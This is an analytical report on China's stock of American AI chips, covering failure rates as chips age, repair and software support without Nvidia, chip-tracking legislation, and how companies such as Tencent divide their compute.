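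There is indirect evidence that Chinese labs can build strong models with less compute. GLM-5.3 came close to the best public American models in coding, although Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much on research computing in the year to June 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably uses its compute far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. But the spending figures predate GLM-5.3 by more than a year, and they don't show how much of the difference comes from following other labs rather than from cheaper staff, narrower aims or better engineering. The shares of spending that MiniMax and Z.ai put into final training runs don't show this either.

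Comparisons of public models also make Chinese laboratories look closer to the frontier than they are. Lambert estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models in-house. Lambert thinks this difference in timing is probably the largest reason Chinese laboratories appear to keep up.

Following the leaders also doesn't reduce the compute needed to overtake them, because a company at the front has to spend compute on its own failed experiments. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%, according to DonanımHaber's *Baidu'nun ERNIE-5.0 yapay zeka modeli, küresel ilk 10'a giren ilk Çinli model*. Lin's main reason was that the United States has far more computing power.

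A follower needs less compute than the leader, but its needs still grow at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, so do the needs of a follower that requires a tenth as much. A fixed stock of chips just large enough for the leader's run today would then stay large enough for the follower's runs for about 17 months. If the follower needed a third of the leader's compute, the stock would stay large enough for about eight months.

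## How ageing shrinks the stock

The calculations so far assume that every chip China has acquired still works as it did on arrival. By December 2026 the oldest A100s are about six years old and the H800s more than three. An ageing chip can become less useful in three ways. It can fail. It can keep running but make errors or slow down, interrupting or delaying the training run. Or it can work perfectly but use more electricity and floor space than a newer chip doing the same arithmetic. Published records cover the first two or three years of a chip's life fairly well but contain very little about later years.

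### How often chips fail

The most detailed public record of A100 and H100 failures comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers its logs for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with failed memory. That is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year, though two failures are too few to estimate the H100 rate reliably.

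Errors were far more common than replacements. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, of which 8,863 were illegal memory accesses, which often come from bugs in users' programs. Another 3,857 came from a small control processor on the chip and 1,922 from the links between chips. The H100s had almost no errors in those parts, but their memory was less reliable. Each H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in ten years of running, compared with once in 32 years for each A100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory size, since these H100s had 96 gigabytes and the A100s had 40.

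Delta's figures probably understate how often the chips fail. Its A100s were busy only 51% of the time on average, most users ran small jobs, and its H100s were a version packaged with an Nvidia CPU. IBM has reported much higher failure rates for its AI clusters, at 2–5% of hardware a month according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), or 21–46% over a year. IBM's figure includes hardware that went back into service, but many of the faults needed a repair by the vendor. Nvidia does not offer such repairs for restricted chips in China, so a fault that takes IBM's hardware out of service temporarily can be a permanent loss for a Chinese owner.

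*SSH-Net* (2026) analyses chip failures over the whole working life of Titan, an American supercomputer that used a much earlier generation of Nvidia chips. Of the 19,319 chips studied, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with their computer and 3,093 by an uncorrectable memory error, 22% in total. However, a memory error did not necessarily put a chip out of use, and Titan's hardware had little in common with an H800.

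### Whether older chips fail more often

The closest thing to evidence of wear is *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang et al., 2024), a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The average time between a server's first incident and its second was 719 hours. After the 20th incident, the next one came in 152 hours. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to partial repairs, in which operators replace just enough parts to get a server running again and the other worn parts cause the next fault.

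Some of that fall would happen even if no server wore out, because the average gap after the 20th incident covers only servers that went on to have a 21st, which leaves out the reliable ones.

Other records suggest that some individual machines are especially prone to failure. The phone maker vivo trains its models on several thousand chips of its own, and it cut the cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults, according to its *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Vivo also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so it keeps them out of large runs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a Korean cluster of 504 new B200s, where three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a run.

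An A100 or H100 can replace faulty rows of memory with spares, but it has at most 512 of them. On Azure, 83% of the A100 servers that had replaced rows for more than ten errors ran some jobs noticeably slowly, compared with 6% of those that had replaced rows for one to ten errors. Only 0.18% of all servers had replaced rows for more than ten.

Industry sources quoted by Reuters in July 2025 were much more pessimistic. They said that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that years of round-the-clock work had raised failure rates among China's H100s and A100s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. This is weak evidence because the sources are unnamed and the article draws on people who earn their living from repairs, who see the chips that break and not the ones that keep working. They gave no count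 of chips, and a chip that needs repair isn't necessarily lost.

Still, it is the only estimate for chips of this age in China. Delta's A100 records stop at two and a half years, before wear would be expected to show.

### What different failure rates leave

If an owner loses a fixed share *r* of its chips every year and doesn't replace them, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5% a year, an owner of 10,000 chips loses 500 in the first year and has 81% left after four years, roughly the age of the H800s.

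| Loss per year | Where the rate comes from | Lost per day from 10,000 chips | Left after four years | H800s left of 116,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100 replacements at Delta | 0.1 | 98% | 114,000 |
| 5% | assumption | 1.4 | 81% | 94,000 |
| 10% | assumption | 2.7 | 66% | 76,000 |
| 18% | average life of five years, no repairs | 5 | 45% | 52,000 |
| 39% | average life of two years, no repairs | 11 | 14% | 16,000 |

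The last two rows are worst cases because they use the Reuters range at face value and assume no repairs. A permanent loss of 5–10% a year seems a reasonable guess for heavily used chips without vendor support, but nobody has measured it.

The next table applies those two rates to all the Nvidia chips that China bought legally. The ages are rough averages for the end of 2026, based on when each chip was on sale.

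| Chip | H100-equivalents bought | Average age | Left at 5% a year | Left at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 62,000 | 5 years | 48,000 | 37,000 |
| A800 | 38,000 | 3.5 years | 32,000 | 26,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 3.5 years | 97,000 | 80,000 |
| H20 | 224,000 | 2 years | 202,000 | 181,000 |
| Total | 440,000 | | 379,000 | 324,000 |

On these assumptions, 14% to 26% of the legally purchased chips have already failed. The smuggled chips are mostly younger, so the share lost from the whole stock is probably smaller.

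The loss rate may not be steady. If losses ran at 2% in the first year and doubled every year after that, 73% of the chips would be left after four years, about the same as with a steady 7.5%. But 32% of the remaining chips would be lost in the fifth year. An owner might not foresee this from four years of records.

Chip failures also take working chips out of use, because a server usually holds eight AI chips and large jobs use whole servers. If a company trains on 11,600 H800s for 90 days and loses chips at 5% a year, it loses about 140 chips, or 1.2%, but the failures are spread over nearly 10% of its 1,450 servers. Unless technicians move the working chips from those servers into others, each failed chip leaves seven working ones idle.

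Even so, failures shrink the stock slowly compared with the growth in the compute that leading models need for training. If that compute grows fivefold a year, less than seven weeks of growth widens the gap between the stock and what leading models need as much as four years of 5% annual losses.

### Why one failure stops a whole run

The chips in a training run need one another's results to finish each step, so when one stops, they all wait. The software that passes data between them usually sets which chips are taking part at the start and can't change this mid-run, so losing one means restarting the job and reconnecting all of them.

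Interruptions happen every day in large runs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 chips. The equivalent rate is 4.9 for Lablup's 17 failures in 55 days, and about 3.8 for Meta's older Llama 3 run, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s.

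Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's more recent job. The chips' high-bandwidth memory was the largest cause, at 23%, followed by devices attached to the server's internal connections, at 18%. Faulty arithmetic units had once been the top cause but fell to 7% after Meta isolated malfunctioning chips.

Many interruptions do no lasting damage. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures, and removing a faulty machine fixed another 32.5% (Wan, Liu et al., 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-chip system in which restarting was enough 73% of the time.

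To limit the loss, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. The share of time lost is roughly

(half the checkpoint interval + restart time) ÷ average time between interruptions

The table uses Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and assumes a ten-minute restart. The last column leaves out the time spent saving.

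| Chips in the run | Interruptions a day | Time lost with a checkpoint every 30 minutes | Time lost with a checkpoint every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.6 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 11,600 (a tenth of the H800s) | 3.3 | 6% | 2% |
| 116,000 (all the H800s) | 33 | 58% | 23% |

ByteDance saves at every step by copying each chip's data to the memory and disks of the chip's own machine and neighbouring ones. Training continues during the copying and slows by less than 0.9%. A three-month run on 9,600 chips was productive 97% of the time, about what the formula predicts once the slowdown from saving is included.

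At the scale Chinese companies train at, interruptions waste little time as long as the chips fail at Meta's rate. If old servers had incidents 4.7 times as often, the worst case the Azure figures suggest, a run on 11,600 chips would lose about 27% of its time with half-hourly checkpoints. Checkpointing at every step would cut the loss to about 11%.

The other protection is spare machines. ByteDance keeps enough spares, with software already installed, to cover the failures expected on 99 days out of 100. If vivo's rates apply to each server, a run on 1,200 servers would need about four spares at its improved rate of 0.1% a day and about 36 at its original 2%. Cui and colleagues estimated that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need 5% extra chips when a failed server takes 2.2 hours to return, and 2% when it takes five minutes. Those estimates assume that the server returns, but one that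 never does permanently uses up a spare.

Pooling all the H800s would be harder than the table suggests. With 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and recoveries of up to ten minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. They propose building on data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model, so that only the group with the fault drops out and the others keep training. They estimate that this raises productive time to 80%.

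### Chips that run but go wrong

A chip that stops working is easy to find, but one that gives wrong answers without reporting an error can spoil the whole model, because each training step combines its results with those of the other chips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run on such errors, called silent data corruption, and that Google saw one every week or two while training Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines in a similar case.

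Slow chips are also hard to spot. Lablup's operators repeatedly dropped two servers because training had slowed on them, though the servers reported no fault. Lablup also cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of large jobs had a lagging machine and finished about 35% late on average. Such problems don't necessarily come from age, and another study Lablup cites attributes them mostly to uneven workloads. But a company with no replacements will be tempted to keep a doubtful server in use for longer, and must then choose between losing the server's eight chips and slowing thousands of others.

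### The power that old chips use

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power draw of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 15 years. Since 16-bit speed doubles every 1.4 years, arithmetic per watt has doubled roughly every 1.6 years over the long run, though it has improved more slowly in the latest generations. The table uses Nvidia's rated speed and power for the versions used in eight-chip servers.

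| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Rated power (watts) | Trillion operations a second per watt | Memory speed per watt (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 0.8 | 5 |
| H100 and H800 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 | 5 |
| H20 | 148 | 400 | 0.4 | 10 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 8 |

The A100 needs almost three times as much electricity as the B200 for the same arithmetic. The H20, with its slowed arithmetic, needs even more, though it is four years newer than the A100. But for generating text, where memory speed matters more, the H20 is the most efficient chip in the table.

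An A100's electricity bill is small compared with the price of a replacement. If the server and cooling double the chip's consumption and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it for a year costs about $560. An owner who could freely buy new chips might well retire it anyway, because a B200 does the work of about seven A100s. Switching frees six-sevenths of the servers, network ports and floor space, and leaves fewer machines to break down during a run. Chinese owners mostly don't have that choice. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China's abundant green energy could let its companies get by with more of the less efficient chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*.

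### What five-year-old servers sell for

Prices in China show that age now does little to reduce demand for a chip. By June 2026, five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price and were selling for up to $82,000, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Rambler's *Чипы Nvidia более чем вдвое подорожали на черном рынке Китая*, a Russian summary of the Financial Times report on these prices, puts the rise at from about 200,000 yuan at the end of 2025 to 600,000. One trader told the Financial Times that A100s were selling out very quickly because companies had no choice but to buy older models.

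The same report gives the causes. American, Taiwanese and Malaysian investigators had made smuggling riskier, and Chinese authorities were obstructing imports of Nvidia products. Chinese companies also needed chips to serve users of their new AI products, and domestic chipmakers could not supply enough.

New chips rose in price too. A server with eight Blackwell B300s went from 4 million yuan to more than 8 million, or $1.1 million, in the six months to June. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November sellers were asking as much as $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. A B300 does about seven times as much arithmetic as an A100, so at June prices in China, an A100 server cost a little over half as much as a B300 server for the same arithmetic. Per unit of arithmetic, it still cost about 1.5 times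 as much as a new B300 server in the United States, which sold for around $400,000.

Replacing seven A100s with one B300 would save at most about $4,000 a year in electricity, and the B300 costs around $425,000 at the November price. On these figures, nobody in China will scrap a working A100 to save power, so the A100s will stay in use until they break.

The price also gives a rough idea of how long buyers expect the chips to last. Each A100 in an $82,000 server costs about $10,000. If it rents for a third of the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed for H800s, it would take 1.3 to 2.8 years of constant use to pay for itself after electricity. Rents in China have probably risen with the shortage, which would shorten that time. Even so, someone paying that much for a five-year-old server is counting on at least another year or so of work from it. But buyers can't see how worn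 a used chip is, and traders have reason to quote high prices, so the price is much better evidence of scarcity than of how long the chips will last.

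## Repair, spare parts and software without the manufacturer

When a restricted AI chip fails in China, its owner can't get the warranty replacement available in most countries and has to find a repair shop or take a working chip out of another server. Software is much less of a problem, because anyone can download Nvidia's drivers and programming tools, and recent versions still support the A100, A800, H100, H800 and H20.

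### What an owner normally gets

Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and sources told Reuters that the company usually replaces a defective chip within that time. According to Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide*, a customer without a paid support contract is entitled only to the limited hardware warranty.

The most complete service comes with DGX systems, the servers Nvidia sells under its own name. Their price includes three years of support, according to a March 2026 Nvidia datasheet. An engineer comes to replace failed parts, and in many regions the replacements arrive the next business day. The customer also gets updates to the operating system and the firmware, the low-level software stored on the hardware.

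Many chips reach their users in servers that other companies build. For these servers, under the terms of NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support* (2025), Nvidia's engineers diagnose the fault, but the customer has to get the replacement from the server maker. The customer must also register the address where the chips are installed, and support ends if the chips change owners.

Server makers also end support eventually. Cisco set July 2026 as the last date for adding a service contract to one of its H100 servers, though it may issue security fixes until July 2030. One Stop Systems' *NVIDIA HGX A100 4-GPU 80GB, NVIDIA PCIe A100 80GB CoWoS HBM2* lists April 2024 as the deadline for customers' final A100 orders. Anyone who needs a new A100 today, in any country, will therefore probably have to find old inventory.

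### What may still reach China

US export rules forbid companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally, so Nvidia can't knowingly repair a smuggled chip. The buyer of a smuggled chip would also be unlikely to qualify for paid support, which requires a registered address and a chip that hasn't changed owners.

The law is less clear for chips that Nvidia sold legally before a ban. A long-standing exception in the rules lets a supplier replace parts one for one in equipment it exported lawfully. But the Reuters report on China's repair trade, carried by BNN Bloomberg, states that Nvidia "cannot legally provide repair or replacement items for restricted products in China", with no exception for legal purchases.

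Losing Nvidia's warranty no longer matters much for most of the legal stock. A three-year warranty on the last A100s sold before the 2022 ban ran out in 2025, and one on the last A800s and H800s ran out around October 2026. Only the H20s are new enough to be covered, and their warranties will expire between 2027 and 2028. A Chinese company that could still deal with Nvidia would, like companies elsewhere, have to pay for an extended contract on the older chips.

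Nvidia offers its drivers and its programming platform, CUDA, on public download pages, and continues to develop them with Chinese users in mind. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), the notes for a driver released in August, lists eight-chip A800, H800 and H20 servers among the supported systems and includes the Chinese operating system KylinOS.

One driver won't start on a particular revision of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, if the chip's firmware is too old. An owner who can't get the firmware update has to stay on an older driver.

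### The independent repair trade

Around a dozen small companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips in China by July 2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company that repairs up to 500 AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. The other, which used to rent out chips, can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original price.

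The shops test software, repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose and repair memory faults, and replace broken parts. The larger firm has a test room that can hold 256 servers, where it can run repaired chips under the conditions of a customer's data centre. At eight chips a server, the room could hold 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

No repair shop can make a new processor or stack of high-bandwidth memory, so shops that need these parts have to take them from other broken chips. The memory is also hard to replace, because the manufacturer seals the memory stacks and processor of an A100 or H100 into a single package. Replacing a stack means working inside that package, whereas the memory chips on a gaming card sit separately on the circuit board, where a technician can unsolder a bad one.

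The repair trade's capacity looks small relative to the stock of chips. The table uses the earlier counts of legal purchases, ChinaTalk's assumptions about smuggled chips, and guessed annual failure rates of 5% and 10%.

| Chips | Number acquired | Failures a year at 5% | Failures a year at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 and H800, bought legally | 435,000 | 22,000 | 44,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 356,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
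| H20 | 1,495,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 2.29 million | 114,000 | 229,000 |

The two Shenzhen firms could together repair 8,400 chips a year. If all twelve firms averaged as much as these two, the trade could repair about 50,000 a year. That is probably an overestimate, because reporters tend to find the busier shops. It would cover all the failures among the older legal chips and the smuggled ones if 5% failed each year, and nearly two thirds if 10% did. It would fall far short if the H20s were included.

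These capacity figures are almost a year and a half old, and the repair trade has had good reason to grow since. In June 2026 a server of eight A100s cost about 600,000 yuan, or around 75,000 yuan per chip, so a 20,000 yuan repair would pay for itself even if it worked only about a quarter of the time. Large owners can also keep their own technicians and spares, so the shops don't have to handle every failure.

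Repair makes the stock last significantly longer. If repairs save half of the chips that fail, a 10% annual failure rate becomes a 5% annual loss, which leaves 81% of the chips after four years instead of 66%.

### Running without Nvidia's support

The evidence mostly contradicts Nvidia's statement to Reuters that running restricted chips without its approved equipment and support makes neither technical nor economic sense. Nvidia called the idea "a nonstarter", but it had a motive to discourage such use because lawmakers were pressing it over smuggling.

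DeepSeek released V3, trained on H800s, 14 months after the United States banned the chip. The H800 cluster in Wuxi began operating in March 2025, 17 months after the ban. H100s made up much of the repair shops' work, although Nvidia had sold effectively none of them in China. This is evidence that the chips could be used without the manufacturer's support, because owners would not pay to repair chips they couldn't use.

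The economic half of Nvidia's claim is also weak as long as a repair costs a fraction of the price of a replacement. But none of these cases shows how much working time the owners lost to faults that Nvidia's engineers would have fixed quickly. Nvidia's support probably matters more for the new Blackwell racks than for an eight-chip server, because a rack's 72 chips depend on shared links, power and cooling, and few Chinese owners have a second rack to take parts from.

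### How software support ends

Nvidia's software has two layers that become outdated on separate schedules. The driver lets a computer's operating system control the chip. The CUDA Toolkit contains the compiler, which turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of common operations such as matrix multiplication.

Nvidia maintains several versions of the driver at once. Its *Driver Lifecycle* sets a year of bug fixes and security updates for an ordinary production version and three years for a long-term one. *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists fixes for R580, the current long-term version, until June 2028. An owner of A100s or H800s could install R580 now and stay on it for a year and a half.

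Dropping a whole generation of chips takes much longer. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* describes how the company is phasing out support for Volta, launched in 2017, and two older generations. Since CUDA 13.0, released in mid-2025, the toolkit's compiler can no longer build new programs for these chips. Programs built with older toolkits still work, and Nvidia will update the last compatible driver until mid-2028. Volta chips therefore got about eight years of new toolkits and will get about 11 years of driver fixes.

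The table applies Volta's schedule to the generations that make up China's stock. Nvidia has not announced any of these later dates.

| Generation | Main chips | Launched | New toolkits until | Driver fixes until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Ampere | A100, A800 | 2020 | about 2028 | about 2031 |
| Hopper | H100, H800, H200, H20 | 2022 | about 2030 | about 2033 |
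| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 2024 | about 2032 | about 2035 |

Nvidia could end support sooner. In *A100 80G End of Life*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, an apparent Nvidia employee wrote that software support typically lasts at least three years after the last orders and often much longer. If other suppliers stopped taking A100 orders when One Stop Systems did, the three-year minimum would end around April 2027.

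There is no sign that Nvidia plans to stop supporting these chips then. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* lists the features that the company has dropped or plans to drop, and the list includes no generation of its chips. Nvidia is even adding features for the oldest chips in the stock. CUDA 13.2 extended CUDA Tile, a newer way of writing programs, to the A100's generation.

Losing support would hurt gradually, starting when new versions of other software stop working on the old chips. PyTorch, the open-source framework most AI developers use, dropped Volta from some of its ready-made versions because Nvidia's library for neural networks had done so, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. Owners of Volta chips could still use a version built on an older CUDA. A large AI company can also compile PyTorch itself and write its own fast routines,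 as DeepSeek's engineers did for the H800, so it would lose less than a university laboratory.

The owner also stops getting software fixes. CUDA 13.4 fixed a bug, present since a CUDA 12.6 release, that could make some matrix multiplications on Hopper chips give wrong answers. But updates also bring new bugs, and CUDA 13.4 introduced one that can cause wrong results on Blackwell chips. An owner who stays on an old version that has worked well for months gives up some speed and security, but may have a more dependable system.

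If Nvidia supports the A100 for as long as Volta, driver fixes will end when the last A100s China bought before the ban are about nine years old. Many will have broken down by then.

### Tracking and remote disabling

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chipmakers could meet the requirement through inspections, sworn statements from customers or a location signal from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the signal as the hardest of the three to evade.

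A chip's reply time limits how far it can be from a server, because data in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least about 38 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a server in five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but not speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server.

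The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The company's later actions support Foster's account.

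On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

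The Chip Security Act was close to passing by early December. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The act would make it possible to locate chips sent abroad, but not to switch off a chip found in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting.

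Chinese officials have worried about remote control for some time. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security "backdoors". It cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any way for outsiders to access or control them, and argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit. No public evidence contradicts the denial.

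A chip can report its location or check a licence only if its software or firmware is programmed to do so and the network lets the message out. Customers install the Fleet Intelligence program themselves, so the owner of a smuggled H100 can choose not to. Chinese data centres can also block outgoing messages. Inspectors would need permission from the owner and the Chinese government to visit.

Nvidia could put a location or licence check into future drivers or CUDA releases. Chinese owners could avoid it by staying on the versions they already have, but their A100s and H800s would then be in roughly the position of today's Volta chips, several years early. The check would be harder to avoid on new generations of chips, because they don't work with old drivers and their firmware could contain it from the start.

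## Which companies hold the chips and how they divide them

Competing companies own China's American chips, and each divides its share among training, research, its products and, in some cases, customers who rent computing power.

Public evidence on which Chinese companies hold the chips is limited. Epoch AI counts Chinese buyers as a single group. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives estimates for individual developers, but so far only for American ones. The table lists the main published counts that name Chinese owners.

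| Owner | American chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 12,288 in one training run | its own research paper |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s, used to train V3 | its own research papers |
| Alibaba | 1,192 H20s, later cut to 213, for part of its model marketplace | its own test results |
| Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba | about 100,000 A800s ordered in 2023 | Financial Times sources |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | about 1 million H20s requested in early 2025, fewer delivered | Nikkei Asia sources |

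The first three rows, which the companies disclosed themselves, add up to about 15,500 chips, less than 1% of the roughly 2.3 million American chips that China has acquired.

### From the national total to one company's training run

If 5% of the H800s had failed each year, about 97,000 would still work today. Four companies with equal shares would each own about 24,000. If each company used half for research and training and half for serving users, roughly as OpenAI divided its computing in 2025, it would have about 12,000 chips for research and training.

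Final training runs took 10% to 23% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. At those shares, each company's final runs would get the equivalent of 1,200 to 2,700 H800s working all year. At 35% of peak speed, those chips would deliver 1.3 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pretrain one to three models the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is 1–3% of what the 97,000 chips could deliver together.

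The equal shares and the even split are assumptions. A company that kept all its H800s for research and training would have twice as much computing power for that work as the even split implies.

Large companies also have many uses for chips besides AI research. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind can't use much of Google's computing power because Google rents it out or needs it for other work. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have cloud businesses too, and ByteDance and Tencent need chips to choose which videos and advertisements to show people.

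### What Tencent has said about its stockpile

Tencent develops the Hunyuan models, whose recent versions it calls Hy. It is the best case for studying how a company divides its stockpile because its executives have answered investors' questions about its chips several times since 2023.

In November 2023, a month after the United States banned the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop Hunyuan for "at least a couple more generations". According to *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local*, a Reuters report published by BusinessLIVE, Lau wanted to keep most of the high-performance chips for training and move much of the inference to weaker ones. He expected the ban to hurt the cloud business, which rents out such chips.

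In May 2025, five weeks after the United States restricted the H20, Lau ranked the uses of Tencent's stockpile on the *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He put advertising and content recommendation first because they earn money immediately. Another executive said AI could raise click-through rates on certain advertisements towards 3%, from about 1% for ordinary ones in a feed. Training came next, and Lau believed Tencent had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations" of models. Renting chips to cloud customers was a low priority while chips were scarce.

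Lau based this on recent training results, in which Tencent had done well with a smaller cluster. He no longer accepted that each new model needed a larger one. Inference was the bigger problem, because reasoning models and agents generate far more text per question. Lau planned to meet that need with better software, smaller models and other chips, including Chinese ones. He pointed out that doubling the efficiency of inference is as good as doubling the number of chips.

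That November, Lau again told analysts that Tencent had enough chips for its own use. He also said that cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. Tencent's capital spending for the quarter was 13 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier. Management blamed chip supply and denied any change of strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% as AI Investment Bears Fruit*.

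In November 2026, two days after the United States published its rule on renting advanced chips abroad, Lau admitted that the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, as quoted in Ganglani's (2026) *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. But Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no substantial harm to cloud revenue. That business mainly runs inference, and he thought a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips could now run Tencent's more efficient models, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*.

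### Why all of these statements can be true

Lau's earlier statements were about how many more models Tencent could train, and the latest was about how long the next one will take. Because training doesn't use up chips, a stockpile is enough for a few more generations of models if the company can train each one in an acceptable time, which depends on how large the models become.

If a model takes 60 days to train on a fixed group of chips, and each successor needs 2.6 times as much compute as the last (the increase in size from Hy3 to Hy4), the next model would take 156 days and the one after that more than 400. The company could have enough chips for the next model and still finish it late. "A few more generations" was a much easier promise in May 2025, when Lau thought clusters could stay small.

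Tencent bought H20s after its 2023 forecast, so its 2025 forecast rested on a larger stock of chips. The 2023 forecast came true, as Tencent has since released several generations of models.

The warning in November 2026 covered more than the chips Tencent already owned. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports Tencent's explanation that the supply of advanced computing power available to Chinese companies had shrunk, whether they rented it abroad or built their own data centres there. The rule took no chips out of Tencent's data centres in China, but if Tencent had planned to use rented chips for half of a training run, losing them would double the length of the run.

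Mitchell could be calm about the cloud because it depends on different chips. Tencent gave the cloud business more computing power in the third quarter of 2026, reversing its 2025 priorities. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, credited faster cloud growth partly to putting more compute into model services and GPU rental, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The shift need not have slowed Hunyuan if most of the extra compute came from chips that Tencent wouldn't have used for training. Mitchell's remark that model services and Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, can run on domestic chips supports this reading, though it doesn't cover GPU rental.

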